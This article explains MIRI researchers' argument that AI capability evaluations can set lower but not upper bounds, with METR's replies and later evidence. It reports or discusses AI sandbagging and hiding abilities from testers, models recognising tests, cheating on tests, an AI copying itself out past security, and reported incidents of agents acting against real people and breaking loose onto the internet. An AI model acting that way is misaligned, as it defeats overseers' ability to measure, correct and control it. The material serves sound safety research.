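# MIRI's Technical Governance Team on what AI evaluations can and cannot do

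## What AI capability evaluations are and what they assume

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tests that matter most for safety look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, helping someone make a biological weapon, or earning money and renting servers without human help. Some consist of questions with known answers. In others, the testers give the model a computer and a goal and watch how far it gets. In uplift studies, people attempt a task with and without the model's help, and the testers compare the results. A low score on any of these tests is reassuring.

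Developers need such tests because training rewards better performance over an enormous range of material, and the abilities that emerge include some that nobody aimed for. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once called predicting the next model's abilities "a fun guessing game". Anthropic (2026) announced in April that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had abilities that could reshape cybersecurity, and brought in large technology companies to help secure critical software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. Its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, and Anthropic learned of them by watching what the model could do.

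In late 2024, Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published two papers on how much capability evaluations can prove. *Declare and Justify*, published in November, lists what must be true for a low score to mean that a model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, published in December, argues more broadly that evaluations can establish a minimum level of capability but can never show the upper limit of what a model can do.

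MIRI is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It spent most of its twenty-odd years on AI alignment, the problem of building smarter-than-human AI that does not cause a catastrophe. In 2024 it announced that this work was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and according to its *Research* page, it now focuses on trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. Thiergart, a computer scientist, founded MIRI's Technical Governance Team in February 2024 to do the technical research behind that policy work, and MIRI now lists her as the team's former research lead. Barnett, who trained as a physicist, joined MIRI in December 2022 to work on alignment and later moved to the new team. Their employer wants AI development to stop, which is relevant to their criticism of a system that lets it continue. Their argument should still be judged on its merits, and the companies they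 criticise had already conceded some of it.

### Company rules that hang on a test result

The paper was written with three company policies in mind, each of which ties a test result to an action. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Its model at the time, Claude 2, was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on a set of tasks designed to detect early signs of self-replication. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the security measures for that level were ready.

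Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It aimed to set the alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the alarm threshold could grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level, which leaves room for training to continue while the testers finish. This calculation works only if somebody knows how dangerous abilities grow with compute.

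OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) used four grades, from low to critical, in each of four areas: hacking, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it was graded medium or below with its safeguards on, and would develop it further only if it was graded high or below. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) defined "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a given path. It also described "early warning evaluations", meant to warn the company before a model reached one of those levels. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as running more precise tests. Both companies have since revised their policies.

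Under rules like these, a developer must stop work if a model scores high but can otherwise continue. A false alarm delays the developer, while a falsely low score lets it deploy a dangerous model or keep one under too little security. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in its own policy, writing that it was "not currently possible to truly upper-bound the capabilities of generative models". Its remedy was the buffer and serious effort at elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

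Developers sometimes treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Declare and Justify* addresses the regulatory question of whether they must do so.

### From a low score to a claim of safety

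Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reduce the testing of an existing model to four steps:

1. Work out the ways in which the model could cause harm.
2. Design proxy tasks, which are safe test tasks that stand in for the dangerous real ones.
3. Try to get the model to do the proxy tasks.
4. If it can, act: hold back the release, for instance, or stop training until the risk is dealt with.

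If a model cannot do the tasks, the procedure has no fifth step, and developers infer that the model is unlikely to have the dangerous ability and go ahead. This inference can be the core of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a given use. Barnett and Thiergart argue that the inference needs three assumptions, which developers seldom state.

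How well the assumptions hold depends on whether the risk is misuse or misalignment. Misuse risk is the risk that people use an AI system to do great harm. Misalignment risk, which the authors usually discuss under "autonomy", is the risk that the system itself acts harmfully because of aims it has acquired. The company policies covered the two unevenly. Anthropic listed both. Google DeepMind had an "autonomy" category, but it covered people misusing autonomous models and left misaligned AI to future versions of the policy. OpenAI asked for dependable evidence of alignment only for risks it graded "critical".

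A hacking test shows how a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from an evaluation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Suppose a new model gets stuck at step 20, and its developer concludes that it could not carry out a serious cyberattack.

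**Complete threat modelling.** The conclusion assumes that the developer has thought of every way the model could do harm by hacking. AISI notes that the attacker in its ranges already has access to the network, so the ranges provide little evidence of whether a model could trick an employee into handing over a password. They would also miss a model that hid malicious code in a software library that thousands of companies install. A developer can narrow such gaps for misuse by asking experts what real attackers would try. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption may be justifiable in cases of misuse, though hard to justify against a well-funded state. It is much harder to justify for a misaligned model, which may notice routes that no human has thought of. Harm can also occur before release, so a list of threats that begins on release day is incomplete. In July 2026, according to AISI's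 *Incident Report* (2026), agents undergoing a routine hacking test took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

Concluding that a model can't do a real task because it failed a proxy task assumes that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task, not just correlated with it. AISI notes that its ranges lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Those gaps make the test easier than an attack on a well-defended company, so they tend to produce false alarms and little false reassurance. The order of the steps is a bigger worry. A range arranges its weaknesses in a chain, so a model stuck at step 20 goes no further, but a real company may have a forgotten server that lets an attacker skip that step. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers who understand attacks as well as the attackers do could justify the assumption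 that the proxy is necessary when the concern is misuse. They see no clear way to justify it for misalignment, since an AI system might succeed by inhuman methods that don't require the skill being tested.

**Adequate elicitation.** The model may have been able to finish the range without the developer finding out. The simplest cause is too few attempts. When AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. At a 30 percent success rate, three independent attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). A cap on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, can also cause failures. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports researchers' view that success rates in hacking tests would climb steeply without one. A model with safety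 training may also refuse a task that it could do, a source of false negatives that Anthropic warned about in its policy in 2023.

For misuse, testers can address these problems by giving themselves more access than any attacker will have. They can take a version of the model that has had no safety training and train it further on hacking, while the public gets only monitored access to the finished product. If the testers still fail, an attacker with less access probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning as a possible justification. It depends on the public never getting the same access, which is hard to ensure for a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download or a thief can copy.

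The same reasoning fails for misalignment, where testers have no human attacker to outdo and must get close to the true limit of what the model can do. They could miss that limit because they have not discovered a better elicitation method, or because the model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on the test). Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to justify the assumption of full elicitation in this case. The problem was still open in mid-2026, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) stated that one of the most urgent research needs was for evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

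### Forecasting the next model

Some models may be too dangerous even to create, because someone could steal them or they could escape the developer's control. Testing such a model after it is finished would be too late. Developers therefore try to predict dangerous capabilities before they appear, using a procedure that Barnett and Thiergart describe in five steps. Evaluators first work out how future systems could cause harm. They then identify precursor capabilities, which are lesser abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones. Next, they design proxy tasks for the precursors and try to get current models to do them. If a model shows the precursors, the developer stops development or deployment until it has sufficient precautions in place.

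This takes seven assumptions, and the authors think poorly of most of them.

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's verdict |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every threat relevant to the next models | Possibly justifiable for misuse, though not yet; not feasible for misalignment |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursors well | Same difficulties as with existing models |
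| The dangerous ability cannot develop without the precursor | No rigorous justification at present |
| Evaluators elicit the precursors adequately | Same difficulties as with existing models |
| The compute gap between precursor and danger is wide enough for tests to catch the precursor in time | No robust justification |
| Evaluators track everything that raises capability, including data, architecture and algorithms as well as compute | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
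| Forecasts from the tests are accurate enough to rely on | No track record yet |

It is sometimes fairly safe to assume that a model will gain one ability before another. For example, it will very likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But nobody has a general method for showing that one ability must come before another, and two abilities may appear together if both depend on something else the model has just learned.

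The company policies depend on the assumption about the compute gap. Anthropic's buffer assumes a sixfold gap. Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and designed its warnings to go off at least a factor of six before the critical level, so at worst the next test would come due just as a model reached that level. These margins are sensible if abilities grow smoothly, but if abilities jump, a model can trigger no warning on one test and gain a dangerous ability before the next. Barnett and Thiergart see no way to predict how large the gap is or whether there is one.

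A good record of past forecasts would help even without a theory. The authors doubt there will be time to build such a record, because only a few generations of models may separate harmless systems from dangerous ones, and a new algorithm could break a forecasting method that had worked until then.

### Declare, justify or stop

Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run evaluations even when the assumptions fail, because the results are informative. But they object to using a low score as proof of safety when nobody has defended the steps in between.

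MIRI's Technical Governance Team proposes that any regulation based on evaluations should require developers to publish a list of their assumptions and a justification for each, leaving out anything that would alert malicious actors to new threats. Independent experts would then review the justifications. Development, and certain deployments, would have to stop if the tests show a high enough probability that a system is dangerous, or that future systems will be dangerous before adequate security is ready. They would also have to stop if the developer's justifications are missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability".

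The paper calls this a practical measure for transparency, which describes the duty to publish, but the halting rule goes much further. According to the paper, nobody can currently justify the assumptions of full elicitation for misalignment, the necessity of precursors, or the compute gap. A regulator who accepted this and applied the rule strictly would have to halt any high-risk development whose safety rests on those assumptions, whatever the test results. How much development would stop depends on which systems count as high-risk and what probability counts as "very high", and the paper gives no number for either.

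## Barnett and Thiergart's argument about what evaluations can and cannot show

In the second of the two 2024 papers, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart say that what a test result proves depends partly on whether the model exists yet, since testers can try out an existing model but have to infer the abilities of a future one. It also depends on the risk, because they think testers may be able to assess misuse, while misalignment "may prove intractable".

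### What a test result can establish

Barnett and Thiergart treat a model's success on a task as conclusive evidence that it can do at least that much, and they call this a lower bound on the model's capabilities. Developers must guard against every ability they have seen. They should also guard against abilities beyond those, but they cannot tell from the test how far beyond.

The bound applies to the test task and may not carry over to the real one. If a model answers 60 percent of a standard set of security questions correctly, testers can expect about 60 percent on other questions from the same set, but real attacks don't come from a standard set. Barnett and Thiergart mainly worry that a model will do better outside the test, where it can use methods that the testers never tried. It can also do worse. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, point out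 that a hacking puzzle always contains a bug and the solver always knows how to reach it, whereas much of real security research is finding the right place to look. A perfect score on such puzzles proves skill at puzzles, but "conclusive" is too strong a word for it as evidence of real-world hacking ability.

Barnett and Thiergart also accept that testers could in principle assess how much an existing model adds to the risk of misuse. To do this, the testers would have to be better than every likely attacker at finding ways to do harm and at getting the model to help. Their privileged access gives them an advantage only while the model's weights stay secret. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

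Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but a government may have more money and expertise, and its methods are classified, so testers cannot know what standard they have to beat. This may not matter much while models are worse at hacking than a government's own staff, who can more easily do the job themselves. It matters once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks cheap enough to run in huge numbers, and even a fairly mediocre model might make them that cheap. Barnett and Thiergart thought the tests of 2024 were nowhere near this standard. They considered it extremely likely that testers would overlook important threats or fail to draw out a model's full ability.

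Tests have other uses that don't depend on proving a model safe. They help researchers learn how abilities develop with model size, data and algorithms. Their results can alert the public to jobs that AI is likely to automate, or to power concentrating among the owners of the best systems. They also give policymakers a shared set of facts to use in their debates.

### Why a low score sets no upper bound

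Testers have no principled way to tell when they have got the best possible performance out of a model. More training, better tools or a new way of prompting may let it do a task it previously failed. Barnett and Thiergart illustrate this with a hacking test from 2024, though the result in the original sources is slightly different from the one in their paper, and more striking.

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) tested models on short, randomly generated programs with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets an overlong input spill into neighbouring memory. A model got half a point for overwriting a particular number in memory and a full point for replacing it with a value in the required range. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored 0.05 on average. Barnett and Thiergart report that it exploited 5 percent of the vulnerabilities, but the average includes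 half points.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand tested the same model with Project Naptime, a set of tools based on those a human security researcher uses. The old prompt had required the model to answer without giving any reasoning. Naptime let the model read the code, do calculations in Python, run the program in a debugger and correct its mistakes, for up to 16 steps per run. They also reran the old prompt, giving the model up to 20 tries.

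| GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests | 1 try | 10 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt, rerun by Glazunov and Brand | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Project Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model scored far lower in twenty tries with the old prompt than in one run with the tools, so extra tries alone do not explain the jump. Every success Glazunov and Brand saw with the old prompt also earned only half marks. In their reruns, the same model therefore went from fully exploiting none of the programs to exploiting all of them.

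Smaller changes also raised scores. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, rose from 0.26 to 0.72 over twenty runs. On a harder set of memory tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 with twenty runs, 0.68 with forty, and 0.76 with twenty runs that were twice as long. The testers could not tell from these scores when to stop making such changes.

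The harder set also shows how a high score can mislead. GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 on it, but Glazunov and Brand then noticed that some of the programs could be crashed in an easy way the test's designers had not intended. The score fell to 0.55 once that flaw was removed.

The model with the low score does not appear to have been a dangerous hacker. Bhatt and colleagues had judged that the models of early 2024 were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it. Despite much better scores, Glazunov and Brand still thought that such tools needed substantial progress before they could make a real difference to security researchers' daily work. The case is good evidence that a competent team can badly underestimate a model, but it doesn't show that every team will, or by how much.

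Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up skills from material in its prompt, a process called in-context learning. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might therefore succeed if someone supplied the right instructions or examples, and testers cannot easily predict whether it would.

If testers look for an ability and don't find it, that is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose they think the model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and their methods would reveal the ability, if it were there, with probability *e*. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability falls from a half to (1 − *e*)/(2 − *e*), which is about 9 percent if *e* is 0.9 and 33 percent if *e* is 0.5. But nobody knows *e*, and it could be close to zero for a model that deliberately fails the test, so the testers may have learned almost nothing.

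### Forecasts and the safety buffer

Barnett and Thiergart use "safety buffer" to mean the margin that Anthropic and Google DeepMind left between a precursor capability and a dangerous one. If a test finds no precursor, the developer treats a certain amount of further scaling as safe. Barnett and Thiergart argue that OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's revised policy of 2024 implicitly depended on the same idea.

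The buffer fails if the gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability is shorter than the interval between tests. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, but the real gap is only threefold. A model passes a test at 1 unit of compute. The precursor appears at 1.1 units and the dangerous ability at 3.3, but the next test is not due until 4. More frequent testing would solve this if the developer knew how short the gap was.

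Testing for a precursor ability would not help if the dangerous ability arrived at the same time, because there would be no period in which a test could give warning. A better elicitation method could unlock both abilities at once in an existing model, without any extra training compute. A fundamental breakthrough could also skip the expected sequence of abilities.

A failed forecast does less damage when the danger is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model and decide not to release it, provided nobody has stolen it. If the model is misaligned, that test may come too late. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that gets past the company's security and copies itself to an outside server.

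### Misuse and misalignment set different standards

A model might be able to find a kind of software flaw that no human knows about, even though nobody has discovered how to make it do so. Until someone does, criminals can't use this ability, so testers can ignore it when assessing misuse. But a misaligned model acting on its own wouldn't need anyone to find the method, and it might use abilities that every human tester had missed.

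The central asymmetry in the paper is that testing for misuse requires matching what other people can get out of a model, while testing for misalignment requires matching what the system can do by itself. Barnett and Thiergart see no reason to think that human methods can do the latter.

The asymmetry also qualifies the claim that tests set no upper bounds. Testers who reliably outdo attackers do get an upper bound, though only on what those attackers can achieve with the model. That bound may no longer hold once someone invents a better method. Project Naptime appeared two months after the benchmark it overturned, and a developer who has already released a model's weights cannot take them back.

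Misalignment adds uncertainty about what a system would do with its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart call the aims and tendencies that a model acquires in training its "propensities", and write that researchers understand them very poorly. A model with harmful aims might deliberately underperform on a hacking test so that its developer settles for weak security.

Some researchers have proposed using fine-tuning, a round of further training, to reveal skills that a model is hiding. For example, if it is hiding its ability to find a known type of flaw, testers can train it on worked examples until it gives the correct answers. They can't do this for a type of flaw that no human has identified, or for any other skill beyond the human level, because they have no correct answers to train it on.

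That argument is sound for training on examples, but testers can sometimes reward results instead. In the Naptime tests, a computer checked whether the model had succeeded. A developer could use such a check to reward successes that no human had demonstrated. This would work only for harms that someone has thought of and can safely check, and only if the model sometimes made a real attempt, since otherwise it would never earn the reward. Barnett and Thiergart do not discuss this method, which limits their point about fine-tuning but does not refute it.

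Testers can also look for bad aims directly by setting a honeypot, a situation in which a model appears to have a chance to do harm without anyone noticing. If the model takes the chance, the testers have evidence of bad aims. If it behaves well, it may be aligned, but it may also have recognised the test or behaved well for reasons that won't hold in a situation unlike any in the test. A honeypot can therefore reveal misalignment but not prove alignment, just as a capability test can reveal a skill but not prove its absence.

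Nearly two years later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers still had no agreed way to measure the risk that more capable AI systems would work against human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but Cotra noted that outsiders find it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

### Threats that nobody thought to test for

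Barnett and Thiergart think gaps in testers' lists of threats will become a bigger problem as models' abilities diverge from humans'. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that every biologist had missed.

Two further developments would make this problem worse. If a system can teach itself new skills after release, a test describes only the abilities it had on the day of the test. If AI systems take over AI research, progress may be too fast for human testers to keep up with, and they may no longer understand the research well enough to know which abilities to look for.

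### What "cannot be overcome" means

Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental and write that evaluators cannot overcome them "within the current paradigm", which for them means measuring a system's capabilities by watching its behaviour. They don't rule out that researchers might one day prove things about a system from its internal workings, or from a theory of how training shapes it.

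With that qualification the claim is hard to deny, though part of it applies to anything people test. No number of lorries driven over a bridge proves that it will hold the next one. Engineers trust the bridge because they have a theory of how steel behaves under loads they haven't tried, and because the bridge doesn't behave differently when inspectors are present. Testers of AI have no comparable theory, and the system may behave differently when it is being tested. The paper's argument depends mainly on these two differences. It still allows fair confidence from thorough testing when a model is weak and shows no sign of hiding its abilities.

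MIRI's wider position goes much further. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which MIRI presents on its website as an account of that position, argues that building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, would be expected to cause human extinction. Its contributors include MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book argues that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default.

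*The Problem* compares testing a superintelligence to judging whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. The player has nothing real to gain, so you learn nothing from their good behaviour. A superintelligence in a test environment likewise has no real opportunity to take over, and even fairly unintelligent people can manage to behave well until they get such an opportunity. Researchers might develop a theory that predicts real behaviour from test behaviour, but they could test it fully only by giving a superintelligence a genuine opportunity to take over. If the theory were wrong, they would not get a second try.

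The essay's Go example is also relevant to safety buffers. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A developer waiting for a program to reach professional level would have had little time to react. One board game is weak evidence about general abilities, but it shows that a system can move quickly through the range of human ability.

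Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests cannot show whether a system is safe, whereas *The Problem* argues that a superintelligence very probably won't be, and puts the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond aggressively. A reader can accept that nobody can verify a system's aims without accepting any estimate of how bad those aims are likely to be. Barnett and Thiergart also allow that better tools for looking inside models might help, but *The Problem* holds that the prospects would be grim even with effective tools of that kind, because the same internal machinery makes a superintelligence both useful and dangerous.

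Critics dispute that a test is uninformative just because the test situation differs from the real one. A commenter quoted in the online discussion *A Non-Review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* agrees that a setting where mistakes are survivable differs from one where they are fatal, but replies that the two may be alike in the relevant respects. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. This is a fair objection to the general argument, since tests always differ from reality in *some* way. It is weaker against a system that can tell the two settings apart and has a reason to act differently in them, which is the case that worries MIRI. How often such systems will arise depends on training and can't be inferred from the board-game comparison.

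Specialists still disagree widely about aligning superintelligence. In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) transcribed, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions could not do it. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at AISI and several AI companies, indicated that he strongly disagreed.

Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI models can cause harm before they are released. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien describe an episode that fits this warning, though the agents involved were not superintelligent, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026). They write that AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose within the company in May 2026 and soon reached the internet.

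### Recommendations, and red lines set by unreliable tests

Barnett and Thiergart ask what should replace the reliance on evaluations and reply that they "do not have an adequate answer". They offer five preliminary measures:

- Independent auditors should get the same access as the developer's own staff, including the right to fine-tune models and to use versions without safety training. The auditors could test first, let the developer run its own tests, and then review those and follow up.
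- Developers should set conservative red lines and stop development if a test shows that a model has crossed one, until they can make a principled case for safety. Trusted outsiders should be able to verify that they keep to this.
- Developers should spend much more on security, in several layers, against foreign states, disloyal employees and AI systems that try to copy themselves out.
- They should monitor their systems continuously for signs of misalignment.
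- Funders should support research that could eventually replace the present dependence on capability tests.

The audits and security measures help most with misuse, because they help testers find more and prevent attackers from catching up. For misalignment, the list offers little beyond watching for trouble and hoping that research succeeds, and Barnett and Thiergart say that audits do not fix the fundamental limits.

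Barnett and Thiergart distrust low scores much more than high ones, which explains why the red lines rely on tests that they warn against trusting in the rest of the paper. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the developer knows that the danger has arrived, and any further delay is hard to defend. A test result can therefore mark the *latest* point at which a developer must act, but it cannot show that acting earlier was unnecessary.

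Since a model's real abilities may exceed its test results, the red line has to be well below the dangerous level. How far below is a matter of judgment. The paper gives no figure, and calculating one would require knowing how much the tests miss, which Barnett and Thiergart say nobody knows. They are more definite that companies should keep their commitment after a model crosses the line. They expect companies to face economic and political pressure to apply a quick fix, or to argue that the science of testing is too immature to justify a halt.

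A developer whose model stays below every red line will be tempted to treat that as permission to continue. Barnett and Thiergart therefore insist that test results must not be the only trigger for precautions or the main basis for policy. They do not name another trigger in the paper. MIRI's team later proposed using a limit on training computation as a trigger, which a government could apply without testing the model.

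## The case for relying on evaluations, and the evidence since 2024

The people who build capability evaluations concede much of what Barnett and Thiergart say about them. Beth Barnes founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and advises companies on rules tied to the results. In July 2024, four months before the first MIRI paper, she told Daniel Filan, in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that "we don't have good evidence of upper bounds". She had not ruled out that the right trick might make even GPT-4, by then more than a year old, do far more than anyone thought it could.

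She still thought the tests were worth building. She described METR's aim as keeping dangerous AI from taking the world by surprise, and a test can help with that even if it doesn't prove a model safe.

### The defenders' case

Barnes designs a test by starting with a story of how something very bad could happen, then listing what a model would have to do in that story, such as finding computers to run on while a government tries to stop it. The best stand-in for those activities might be a task that lasts weeks and costs tens of thousands of dollars in computation. From there, METR works towards shorter and cheaper tasks, trying to keep track of the realism lost at each step. Ordinary benchmarks are not derived this way. A medical exam is a fair guide to how good a doctor someone will be, but a much worse guide to what a model can do in a hospital.

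Barnes's evidence on elicitation comes from a forecast METR made when it tested GPT-4 before release. METR predicted how quickly the public would get more out of the model than its own testers had, and the public's gains were at the low end of that prediction. Barnes said models did improve a good deal after release, but mostly because the developer kept training them, not because someone found an especially effective prompt. This is one team's forecast about one model, and the Project Naptime result is a counterexample on a narrow set of tasks. Still, the forecast is a small part of the track record that Barnett and Thiergart find missing.

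Barnes also described evidence that would reassure her more. Testers could collect examples of a decision that any dangerous plan would require, such as recognising that a strategy has failed, and train the model on them. If the model still could not learn to make the decision, a clever prompt would be unlikely to get it to do so. But she said that models given a reasonably large set of examples usually learn to do about as well as people.

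Chris Painter, METR's policy director, made the practical case for relying on evaluations in a February 2025 talk. A company makes what Painter calls an inability argument when it claims that its model is safe because the model cannot do something dangerous (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*). To support this argument, testers set harder and harder tasks until the model starts to fail. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues were among the researchers who proposed that developers should justify a release with a safety case, as do the aviation and nuclear industries, which don't wait for certainty.

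Painter thinks tying safeguards to test results also avoids a stale argument about how fast AI will advance. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far off can accept the rule because they expect it never to be triggered, and if they are wrong, the company has already decided what to do. Painter had seen these policies lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realised that unfinished safeguards might delay the next model. The extra hiring helps whether or not the tests can set an upper bound.

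### What a clean result is worth

An example with invented numbers shows where the two sides disagree. Of 1,000 models, 200 have a dangerous ability, so any one model has a 20 percent chance of having it before testing. The tests raise no false alarms, but they miss the ability in 30 percent of the models that have it. So 860 models pass, 800 of them harmless and 60 dangerous. A model that passes has about a 7 percent chance of being dangerous, almost two-thirds lower than before testing.

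If the tests miss the ability 95 percent of the time, 990 models pass and 190 of them are dangerous. A model that passes then has about a 19 percent chance of being dangerous, which is almost the same as without testing.

More testing helps only if the mistakes are independent. With a 30 percent miss rate, a second round of independent tests would bring the chance that a passing model is dangerous down to about 2 percent. But if 20 of the 200 dangerous models deliberately hide their ability on every test, they will pass every round, and the chance can never fall below 20 in 820, or about 2.4 percent. The dispute is therefore over the miss rate and whether anyone can know it for a system that may be hiding its ability.

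*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024), which appeared in the same month as Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, gives a formal model of the miss rate. It places danger on a single scale and assumes that each stretch of the scale has tests of some sensitivity *r*. If *r* is constant and a model is a distance *d* past a danger threshold, the chance that every relevant test misses it is exp(−*rd*). The miss rate is 95 percent when *rd* is about 0.05 and 30 percent when *rd* is about 1.2. With the same tests, a model therefore has to be more than twenty times as far past the threshold for the miss rate to fall from a useless 95 percent to a useful 30 percent.

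As a remedy, Bova and colleagues suggest building tests for more severe dangers as well as tests close to what current models can do. Like MIRI's team, they treat test results as a lower bound, and they admit that measuring a test's sensitivity is usually hard.

### Can testers undo deliberate failure?

The best experiment on this question comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AISI, working with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to do badly on certain tests while keeping the underlying ability. A blue team had to say which models were sandbagging, and on what.

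In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could question the models and inspect their internal activity, but could not train them. It judged only one of the five models correctly, accusing all three innocent models and missing one of the two guilty ones. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could train the models on a few worked examples. It then judged two correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

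The blue team clearly failed at detection, but recovering the hidden ability went much better. Training on a single correct example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so the blue team could not treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a tester who wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof, and can train every model this way and use the higher score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do so for now.

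This is the strongest evidence for the defenders' claim that fine-tuning can recover hidden abilities, but it has limits. The example had to come from the same task, since training on other tasks did not work. Someone also had to supply a correct answer, which Barnett and Thiergart say testers will lack once a model's skills go beyond human ones. The tests had clear right answers, unlike most dangerous projects. The models also had no reasons of their own for failing. The paper warns that if a model had such reasons, its hidden abilities might be harder to recover, or it might be easier to catch if it wrote those reasons down. The study gives good grounds for thinking that testers can get the miss rate low on known tasks with known answers.

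When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review helped show that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming, and it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the scores were not misleading. METR added that the approach would need considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

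### When the tests run out

Within two months of Barnett and Thiergart's second paper, Painter, METR's head of policy, said that inability arguments were getting harder to make for almost every threat. METR had spent months devising AI research tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day, and models were already doing about as well as people did in the first two hours. He expected models to master the full-day tasks soon. He thought companies should prepare for safety cases that rest on monitoring, internal controls and alignment, and perhaps for rules triggered by incident reports or by how people use a model. His position on this was fairly close to MIRI's.

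The measurements have since become harder to interpret. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks before its release, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating (exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden shortcuts). METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Testers who count a cheat as a success may credit the model with an ability it lacks, but if they count it as a failure, they may overlook a model that could have done the task honestly. Five months later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, to which Barnes contributed, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities models need for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

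On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking ability, the top level on its own scale, in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI calls a model critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

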